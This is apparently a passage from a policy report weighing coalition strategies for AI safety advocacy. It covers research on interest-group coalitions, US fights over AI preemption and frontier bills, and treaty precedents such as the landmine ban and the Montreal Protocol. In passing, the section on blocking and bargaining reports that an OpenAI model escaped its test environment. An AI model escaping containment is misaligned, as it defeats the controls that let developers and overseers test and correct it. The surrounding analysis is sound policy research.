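Leicht's two essays differ on who would fund these groups. In the earlier one, he hoped that partisan groups, or groups devoted to subjects such as labour or security, would find donors who would never fund a general AI safety group. The later plan relies on newly rich AI company employees. These employees' views range from nationalising AI companies to leaving them in charge, and some are Republicans. But all the groups they fund would still depend on AI companies' share prices.

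### Power from concentration

Other advocates think that dividing the field would weaken it. A super PAC of the kind danieleth describes influences politicians by giving them something to hope for or fear. One committee with $100 million can threaten them much more easily than ten committees with $10 million each that disagree about whom to punish.

themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, argues for unity on other grounds. The author, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, sees AI safety as a fight against corporate power. Any rule that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe will also reduce the companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when such a rule is close to passing. If this is right, a portfolio that includes groups close to a company contains members who will defect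 at the worst moment.

Leicht replies that the first money given to a political camp achieves the most. It pays for someone to develop a message the camp will accept and to convince a presidential candidate or a handful of legislators. Later money mostly goes into trying to win elections, and even the $19 million spent in support of Bores was not enough to win his.

In the worked example, suppose a donor splits one budget between two groups tied to different parties, and halving each group's money halves its chances, to 0.20 and 0.025. The probability that at least one rule passes is then 1 − 0.80 × 0.975 = 0.22, almost the same as the 0.225 for one group with the whole budget. Funding one group is clearly better only if halving a group's budget cuts its chances by more than half. That is plausible for advertising meant to frighten politicians, but much less plausible for policy research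 or for introducing a senator to an expert.

A set of separate groups also takes time to build. New groups need a track record in Washington, senior staff with good reputations and months to test their messages. Experienced political operatives rarely let a safety funder choose their tactics, so a donor who wants variety has to give up control. Leicht accepts this loss of control and advises future donors to announce early which causes they would fund, so that groups can start work before the money arrives.

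### Groups that belong to several coalitions

Political scientists have studied a different kind of portfolio, in which one group joins many coalitions. Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz studied 115 interest groups involved in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, which added prescription drugs to the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They interviewed representatives of 102 of the groups. *How interest groups really gain influence* (Masket, 2013) reports that groups gained influence when their coalition memberships placed them between other groups in the network. Heaney and Lorenz also tested whether belonging to more coalitions, or to larger ones, increased influence, but their results did not support either idea.

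This gives Leicht's argument limited support. A group in the middle can pass information and offers between others that do not meet. If every safety group stayed inside its own camp, none would be in that position. The Future of Life Institute may come closest, having worked with unions, churches, Steve Bannon and the UN. But a group cannot decide on its own to be in the middle, because its position depends on which coalitions the others join.

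A larger study, *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* (Heaney and Leifeld, 2017), examined 171 groups in 74 health-policy coalitions. Each group belonged to 6.25 of the coalitions on average. The researchers asked a representative of each coalition which members led its work, and used ratings from 95 congressional staff to measure how far the members differed in party ties. A one-point increase in that spread, which ranged from 1.3 to 9.8, went with about 30% higher odds that a member counted as a leader. Groups seem to work harder in coalitions whose members have ties to both parties, though mixed membership may just make their efforts more noticeable. In two of the four main models, groups that belonged to more coalitions were less likely to lead each one, so an organisation that joins many coalitions may contribute less to each.

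The interviewed lobbyists disagreed about whether to align with a political party, much as AI safety groups do. One said partisanship brings influence "as long as you are partisan with the right party". Another preferred to stay bipartisan because parties move in and out of power.

*The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries and found that more than 40% spent time building networks with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. Groups that wanted a lasting insider role across many issues did this most, while citizen groups did it less. The survey does not establish whether this helped the groups that did it, but it suggests a sensible way for AI safety groups to divide the work. A policy institute can meet OpenAI's lobbyists every month without upsetting anyone, whereas PauseAI might lose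 volunteers if it did the same.

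## Do mixed coalitions win more policy than close allies?

Supporters of broad coalitions argue that a senator who hears the same request from a teachers' union, a church and a security researcher can grant it without expecting much opposition from constituents. Those who prefer close allies reply that a few people write most of a bill and take calls from lobbyists they already trust. Political scientists have tested the first claim more thoroughly because groups announce their coalitions but don't disclose their phone calls.

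### What gets a bill through committee

Most bills in Congress die in committee without a vote. Geoffrey Lorenz, who had worked with Heaney on the Medicare study, examined which ones committees choose to consider, using more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and records of the interest groups that had publicly supported or opposed each one. Every group had a category, such as food stores or teachers' unions, and Lorenz compared the variety of categories among a bill's supporters with the variety among its opponents. By this measure, an alliance of a doctors' association, an insurer and a drug company is more diverse than an alliance of three doctors' associations.

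Committees favoured bills with diverse support. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz calls the difference to a bill's chances substantial. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and contributions from the political action committees (PACs) of the interests behind a bill were almost unrelated to its progress. Lorenz attributes the preference for diverse support to scarce committee time, which chairs spend on bills that could go further. Diverse support suggests that a bill could, since each supporter matters to voters in different districts.

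Lorenz illustrates this with two Republican bills from 2017. The opponents of the bill to replace the Affordable Care Act represented far more kinds of interest than its supporters did, and it failed. The tax cuts that passed later that year had more opponents than supporters, but the opponents were less varied. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, but they show that the measure can give a different result from a count of organisations.

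The effect was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as they will from January 2027. A varied coalition should therefore help AI safety groups more in the next two years than it did in the last two. A nurses' union or a farmers' association would add much more variety to a letter than a sixth AI safety group, which would add almost none.

The study stops at the committee stage, long before a bill becomes law, and it measures PAC contributions to candidates, which are small and limited by law. It therefore can't show whether super PAC spending on the scale of 2026 works, or whether a lobbyist's long friendship with a committee chair does.

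### When variety hurts

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined whether 122 lobbying coalitions got the policy they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but they did worse on issues that attracted little.

Junk measured attention among lobbyists, not the public, so a safety group can't use polls showing that voters worry about AI to decide which kind of coalition to build. It would learn more by counting the organisations already lobbying on the clause it cares about. When there are many, politicians fear the consequences of a decision that lacks broad support, and the members of a mixed coalition have more reason to overcome their differences. On an issue with little lobbying, cooperation between unlike groups takes just as much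 effort and wins them less.

Preemption attracts about as many lobbying organisations as any AI issue can, so Junk's results favour a broad coalition there. Very few organisations will ever lobby on how a government agency should license the auditors of AI models. A small group of like-minded specialists whom officials trust may do better on a question like that.

*Success through cooperation* (Junk 2019), a companion study of the same five countries, found that groups that cooperated more with other advocates reported more influence. The benefit was greatest for groups that could spend little on an issue and faded for the richest. If the same holds for AI, Encode has more to gain from cooperating than Anthropic does. However, the study measured influence by lobbyists' own perceptions, and people who enjoyed working together may overrate what they achieved.

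### Agency rules and poor groups

A law often leaves the details to a government agency, which publishes a draft rule and invites comments. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments from organisations on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation. They did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business interests. Recruiting partners from both parties may therefore help a group in the Senate but make no difference at an agency such as the Commerce Department.

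An earlier study of federal rules, by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee (2012), found that coalitions had more influence when they were larger and when their members agreed. The result for size conflicts with Lorenz's, perhaps because an agency has to respond to arguments while a committee chair tries to predict votes. The result for agreement points to a disadvantage for broad coalitions, whose members usually find it harder to send one consistent message.

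Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) focuses on groups that lobby for poor people, who have little money and few votes to offer. Phinney argues that such groups gain influence by working with unlike partners, because the combined message is more persuasive. During the fight over welfare reform in the 1990s, for example, feminist and anti-abortion organisations both opposed a national rule that would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. The Senate removed the rule, and the final law left the decision to the states. The two sides didn't have to settle their disagreement about abortion, because they only wanted to remove one clause.

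### Success can attract partners

Coalitions don't form at random, which weakens all of these studies. A lobbyist may sign up because a bill already looks likely to pass and the client would like some of the credit. A committee chair who has decided to advance a bill may also recruit supporters for it. In both cases, the coalition becomes more varied because the bill was already likely to succeed.

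Modest demands can produce the same pattern, because they are easier to agree on and easier to enact. Suppose there are 50 mild bills and 50 strict ones, and coalitions have no effect on whether they pass. Mild bills pass 40% of the time and strict ones 10%. Diverse coalitions form behind 80% of the mild bills and 20% of the strict ones.

| | Mild bills | Strict bills | Expected to pass | Success rate |
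|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse coalition | 40 | 10 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 34% |
| No diverse coalition | 10 | 40 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16% |

To tell whether diverse coalitions improve a bill's chances, researchers need to compare bills that propose similar changes, but it is hard to measure how much change a bill proposes. A researcher who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that diverse coalitions double those chances.

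Junk and Aizenberg acknowledge in *Teaming up with strangers?* that research on why groups join coalitions has been correlational. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, a study of 72 European Union policies, treats the policy context as one reason business and other interests join forces. The same context may also decide who wins. Still, Lorenz's theory predicts that variety will matter more when chairs find it harder to tell which bills are viable. Variety did matter more under divided government, which a simple bandwagon effect might not explain.

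### The climate bill of 2009–10

A much-debated case in American advocacy is a failed attempt to limit greenhouse gases. In 2007 several large environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, joined companies such as General Electric, Duke Energy and BP in the US Climate Action Partnership. The partners agreed on a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Their plan shaped a bill that the House of Representatives passed by 219 to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

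Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed much of the failure on the environmental groups' strategy. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Skocpol argued that they had put their effort into a bargain among insiders, expecting corporate partners to bring Republican votes. Meanwhile conservative activists were turning Republican voters and politicians against climate policy, and the environmental groups had too little organisation outside Washington to push back. Skocpol contrasted them with supporters of that year's health reform, which passed. Those supporters had built a national network of unions and community groups to press Congress from outside.

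Joseph Romm, a climate blogger who had worked in the Clinton administration, replied that President Obama deserved more of the blame for failing to fight for the bill. Other critics doubted that any amount of organising could have won 60 Senate votes during a deep recession, with several Democrats representing coal or oil states. The comparison with health reform is also imperfect, because its supporters applied outside pressure but the White House had also made a private deal with the drug industry. Its success is therefore evidence for combining the two approaches.

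Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) used changes in companies' share prices to estimate how much each stood to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with its lobbying. They estimated that lobbying by companies that expected to gain helped the bill, but companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively, so lobbying overall reduced the bill's chances by 13 percentage points.

The partnership was diverse by Lorenz's measure because it included oil, power, manufacturing and environmental interests. It was also an access strategy, built on close relationships with powerful companies. The case is therefore evidence against coalitions that bring together a broad range of organisations but have a narrow base among voters. A bill's prospects can also affect who stays in a coalition. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, when the bill was already in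 trouble.

### Four fights over AI

The disputes over AI law since 2024 allow some rough comparisons.

| Fight | Coalition | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups, an economic justice group, the actors' union, some leading AI scientists | Safety plans, yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, lawsuits over catastrophic harm | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
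| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials from both parties, consumer and children's groups, some Republicans in Congress | Remove the ban from a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Two of SB 1047's three sponsoring organisations, another safety group and, late on, Anthropic | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The governor signed it |
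| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Safety groups, unions, consumer groups, a conservative congressman | No preemption of state laws | Its sponsors introduced a different bill seven weeks later |

The two California bills make the best comparison because they had the same author, Scott Wiener, the same governor, Gavin Newsom, and similarly broad coalitions behind them. The main difference was in what the coalitions asked for. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes, which had drawn opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress.

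Newsom had also changed his position in a way that made SB 53 easier to sign. When he vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it regulated only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 closely matched that advice. Anthropic's endorsement probably helped, but its qualified support for SB 1047 had not prevented the veto. SB 53's smaller demands and Newsom's request for the advice it matched explain the different outcomes better than a broad coalition or a friendly company's support does.

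### How much 99 votes prove

The House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's 2025 budget bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. The Senate voted to remove the ban on 1 July.

The margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, its opponents needed only four Republicans. Once they clearly had those four, the ban's defenders had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it.

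This episode can also be read as evidence that one well-placed senator matters more than the number of groups involved. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it a day later and backed the amendment to remove the ban. Tennessee had its own law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. But children's groups, state officials and some conservative activists had all attacked the compromise before she abandoned it, so the coalition may have changed her mind.

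The coalition held together through a second attempt at preemption. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes this attempt, which Congress left out of its annual defence bill in December 2025. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The coalition could keep preemption out of a statute, but it had much less influence over a president acting alone.

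### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to:

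- publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally;
- submit to an audit every six months by an organisation that the government had licensed;
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and imminent dangers within 24 hours;
- pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

The draft would also have given the federal testing body, CAISI, a legal basis and $100 million a year. Most AI safety groups would have been delighted with this offer three years earlier.

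Many of them attacked the draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation as well as Public First's Democratic super PAC, called preemption a "generational mistake". The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and the conservative congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The technology industry was not united behind the draft either. NetChoice, a trade group, supported the effort in general but thought the audits were too aggressive.

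Leicht sees this as the drawback of the alliance that had defeated the ban a year earlier. Its members were very good at blocking proposals, but most would never accept preemption in exchange for rules about frontier models. Carson's group had run ads against Trahan in her home state. Leicht says the ads linked preemption to school shootings and ignored the draft's safety rules. He worries that other politicians who care about safety will now expect to be attacked in ads if they propose a compromise.

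In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes a better case for the opposition than the advertisements did. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but still judged it harmful as written, because of the phrase "specifically regulating". No existing preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could predict which state laws the courts would strike down. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Basic accounts of the draft also conflicted. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would not override Illinois's safety law, while Trahan's office said that law would be "federalized".

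On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". The act as described is much closer to the exchange Bullock wanted. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving it.

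We can't tell whose criticism mattered. The sponsors had asked for comments and always planned to revise the draft. Trahan's office had also signalled that it might fix the whistleblower and audit provisions, which specialists had criticised in detail. Loud opposition may have convinced the sponsors that broad preemption was hopeless while friendly experts told them what to write instead, in which case each group made the other more useful.

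### Do broad coalitions block better than they build?

At the federal level, the alliance has stopped preemption twice and enacted nothing, which fits Leicht's view of it. But almost any coalition would have a similar record, because American government makes it easy to block legislation. A bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then past the president. If its supporters have a 70% chance at each of these five stages, they succeed only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that about 60% had produced no change after four years.

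The useful comparison is between broad and narrow coalitions attempting the same thing. Lorenz's results count against a strong version of Leicht's claim, because variety in a coalition seems to help with the first step in passing a law. California, New York and Illinois have also all passed frontier safety laws, but one party controlled all three legislatures, and none of them needs 60% of a chamber to end debate. Similar coalitions may pass more laws in such states simply because the rules make it easier.

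There is still good reason to think that breadth helps more with blocking laws than with passing them. Opponents of a clause can each dislike it for a different reason, as the feminist and anti-abortion groups did, but people who want a new law have to agree on its text. In the September letter to the Senate, 20 organisations agreed on three principles. They told senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", but did not say what to do if the federal standards were stronger. That question would be the most likely to divide the children's groups, unions and safety groups.

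Blocking can also lead to better offers. The 2025 ban would have lasted ten years and given safety advocates nothing in return. A year later the Great American AI Act paired audits with three years of preemption, and by September senators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models. The alliance's apparent strategy of waiting for a better deal may have worked, but AI also changed in the meantime. Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded her to support federal legislation, and an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in the week the FRONTIER Act appeared. Offers might have improved just as much if the safety groups had been more welcoming in June.

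### Where federal law stands

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills must then be reintroduced.

Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms, which came from Senate aides and people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and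 were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

Supporters of close allies have in mind cases like this one, with three senators working from an unpublished text. A group that Klobuchar's staff trusted could have suggested wording in September, while the 20 organisations could only write a public letter about principles. But Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could bring a federal standard, though they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. A group that was close only to this year's negotiators will need more allies.

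### What would settle it

Researchers could start by recording when each organisation joins a coalition. If most partners join before a committee schedules a bill, the coalition's variety may have helped to get it scheduled. If they join afterwards, they probably did so because the bill already looked likely to succeed. Lobbying records and dated letters of support would be enough for a first attempt, which could cover the AI bills that legislators introduce in January.

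Researchers could also compare the wording of each draft of a bill with demands that groups published in advance. For the FRONTIER Act, they could list the changes since June and check which ones broad coalitions had requested and which came only from specialists. This would show whether the coalition got more than a narrower clause on preemption, though it would not reveal private conversations.

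An experiment would test cause and effect more directly. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) recruited congressional staff in Washington for a simulation of health lobbying and varied whether the coalition seeking their attention was credible. A version for AI could give every participant the same proposal for independent audits. Some would receive it from five AI safety groups, some from one safety group, a union, a church, a consumer group and a farmers' association, and others from a single safety group with a note from a former colleague they trusted. Researchers could ask each participant whether they would recommend a meeting. To learn whether the answers predict real decisions, advocates could repeat the experiment with genuine requests to state legislators, randomly assigning each office a version and counting how many agreed to sponsor a bill.

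## Do treaty campaigns work when powerful states stay out?

Supporters of an AI treaty disagree about who should sign first. In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence through a coalition led by the United States and China. Around the same time, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors proposed that middle powers start without either country. Members would put export controls and tariffs on states that stayed out, so joining would become more attractive as the group grew.

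A treaty without the United States and China would leave nearly all the leading developers free to carry on. But if campaigners wait for both countries, companies may build the systems the treaty would cover before anyone signs it. Past campaigns over weapons, chemicals and tobacco tried both going ahead without powerful states and waiting for them.

### Going abroad to press a government at home

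In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out a "boomerang" theory of why activists seek foreign allies. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, activists whose own government won't listen contact international organisations, which rally foreign governments or institutions to press whoever is blocking them. One of the book's cases is Argentina after the 1976 coup, where human rights groups sent evidence of disappearances to contacts abroad and the United States cut military aid.

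Argentina's generals wanted that aid, but few governments can withhold anything the United States badly needs. This limits what an American AI safety group can gain by taking its case to Paris or Tokyo after failing in Washington. The Netherlands is a possible exception, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So far, though, Washington has been the one applying pressure, persuading the Dutch to restrict sales to China.

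Campaigns can also start with international groups. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes how such groups recruit local activists to help remove obstacles they meet in global policy. Western AI safety groups looking for small countries to sponsor a treaty would be doing something similar, and those countries might reasonably ask who wrote the plan.

### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known argument for starting with willing states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and describes how norms develop in three stages. First, campaigners persuade some states to adopt the norm. Other states then imitate them in a "cascade", because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate, or have leaders who care what their peers think. Finally, people stop debating the norm.

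Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it in the eight decades to 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but many that adopted it later faced no such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely begins to cascade, or spread rapidly, before a third of all states have adopted it. Some states are also "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The landmine norm spread without the United States, so not every critical state has to join. Finnemore and Sikkink offered these claims tentatively and conceded that nobody had explained why tipping points occur.

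By this definition, the United States and China are both critical for frontier AI. All other countries together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so nearly all the benefit of an agreement without the United States and China would have to come from changing what those two countries do.

### Four campaigns

| Campaign | Agreed | Main advocates | Powerful states outside | Measured effect |
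|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 1997 | International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Red Cross, Canada | United States, Russia, China | Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 2017 | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, Austria, Mexico | All nine nuclear-armed states | No nuclear-armed state has given up its weapons |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1987 | Atmospheric scientists, the UN Environment Programme, the US government | China and India at first, but both joined by 1992 | Countries phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals |
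| Tobacco convention | 2003 | World Health Organization, health charities | United States, Indonesia | Smoking fell, but researchers dispute the treaty's part in it |

### Landmines: fourteen months without the great powers

In May 1996, governments negotiating by consensus agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited about 50 sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return to sign a ban before the end of 1997. The governments negotiated outside the UN's disarmament bodies, so no single state could block the text. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but left when it did not get them. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

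The Mine Ban Treaty changed what its members did. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stockpiles, and all 12 countries on its list of mine producers are outside the treaty. Its effect on casualties is harder to judge. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, but have since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 in 2025, or 19 a day. That total includes casualties from other unexploded munitions, and half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which joined the treaty.

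The United States kept to most of the Mine Ban Treaty without signing it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance, and it transferred no mines until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Supporters of agreements among willing states can cite this as a strong example, but the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. The treaty therefore cannot have caused that decision, though it may have helped to sustain it.

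American policy since then has depended heavily on who was president. Obama limited use of the mines to Korea in 2014, Trump cancelled the limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and Trump removed it again in December 2025. The policy kept changing even though the treaty kept nearly all its members and gained a few over those years.

The last reversal left some limits in place. In the memo that ended the geographic limits, the Department of War (2025) kept its promise not to use mines that cannot destroy and deactivate themselves, citing American obligations under the weaker agreement of May 1996, which the United States had joined. It also kept some stricter standards of its own, such as self-destruction within 30 days. So the limits that lasted were close to a modest agreement that the United States had accepted, while the ones that came from trying to match the ambitious ban disappeared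 with a change of president. This is one case, but it supports people who would rather have a mild rule that Washington joins.

### When neighbours of an outsider leave

Russia never joined the landmine ban, and it has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, though its terms do not allow suspension.

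A powerful state that stays out can therefore weaken a treaty decades later, as the members who fear it most leave first. But the damage has been limited so far. Lebanon joined as the others left, and 162 countries remain in the treaty, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a charity that clears mines.

AI could put members under this kind of strain much sooner. A country that gave up a capability would want to know whether its rivals had it, and might reconsider in less than 28 years. In September 2026, eight months after leaving the mine ban, Finland helped lead the 22-country declaration that AI must stay under human control. The two decisions are consistent because the declaration did not require Finland to give up a weapon it thought it needed, but a treaty on military AI might require this.

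Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the Ottawa precedent most directly. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that governments should leave the consensus talks in Geneva, where any country can block a treaty, and negotiate a ban among themselves or through the General Assembly. The talks continued. Before a September 2026 meeting, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that countries would agree.

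### The nuclear ban and the missing critical states

The nuclear ban has passed the one-third threshold, but no cascade has followed. It has 75 members, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), or 39% of the UN's 193 member states, and another 26 have signed without ratifying. The treaty had about 65 members in mid-2022, so it has gained roughly ten in more than four years, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

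When 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said a ban that ignored their security concerns could not eliminate a single weapon. Their prediction has held up well. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the UN expects the total to grow. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) notes that nuclear-armed states have been spending more on their arsenals.

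Supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that voters, investors and allied governments gradually withdraw their support. They never expected quick disarmament, and nine years is a short time for such a change. On 4 December 2026 the treaty's first review conference ended with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund. That help could matter a great deal to people who live near old test sites, even if it doesn't reduce the arsenals.

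Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons are still discussing how to verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state joins, according to Kawasaki (2026) in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. They could leave this for later because none of them has warheads to inspect. An AI agreement among countries without frontier developers could make the same mistake, and then have no answer when a country with frontier developers asks how inspections would work.

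### Ozone: the largest user went first

PauseAI and the campaign for AI red lines cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can agree to give up something dangerous. It is the most successful of the four treaties, and its history is evidence for winning over the powerful state early.

The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, in 1978. Its companies resented foreign competitors that faced weaker rules. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer, publicly supported international limits, while British and French producers resisted them. The American government then pressed Europe for deep cuts.

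The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has explained American support for the Montreal Protocol, which cut ozone-depleting chemicals, with the US government's own estimates. The government expected the cuts to cost the United States about $21 billion. It expected the country to gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. A government that already expects to gain from making the cuts itself needs little persuading to join a treaty.

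The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also made sure that countries would lose trade by staying out. The protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it, and members then had to stop importing those chemicals from non-members. The economist Scott Barrett credits these trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success in attracting members. In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes, and China and India soon joined.

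Miotti's plan for middle powers borrows the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and so does Aguirre's call for countries to bar unsafe developers from their markets. Such restrictions are probably the most useful thing AI campaigners can take from the protocol, but the United States can retaliate with tariffs, and a company can lose some foreign sales and still build a dangerous model for use at home. The protocol's restrictions were never tested against the largest consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, because it supported the treaty.

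DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes for CFCs. A frontier developer that accepted a halt would have no obvious substitute to sell in place of its next model, although it might accept testing or licensing requirements that also applied to its rivals.

### Tobacco: measures that work with or without the treaty

Governments negotiated the tobacco convention through the World Health Organization, which adopted it in 2003. The convention's 183 members commit to measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free public places, health warnings and limits on advertising. The United States signed in 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate.

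Research on the tobacco treaty's effects is mixed. Shannon Gravely and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries over the decade to 2015 and found that each additional key treaty measure a country put fully in place was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared cigarette consumption before and after 2003 and found that the treaty had not significantly sped up the worldwide decline. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose in poorer ones.

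Both results can be true if the measures work but the treaty did not cause many governments to adopt them. The United States fits this explanation. Adult smoking there fell from about 21% in 2005 to under 12% in 2022, even though the country had not ratified the treaty. AI advocates should therefore be careful about judging a treaty by its number of signatures, because one that recorded what its members already did would have many members and little effect.

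Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in 2021 that large technology companies fund academic research much as cigarette companies did, to improve their image and influence which questions researchers ask. The tobacco treaty requires members to protect health policy from the industry's interests. A similar rule for AI companies would have kept three chief executives from briefing the Security Council on AI in September. It would also have deprived the council of most of its first-hand knowledge, because outsiders need a company's help to study an unreleased model, though not to study a cigarette.

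### Can anyone see a violation?

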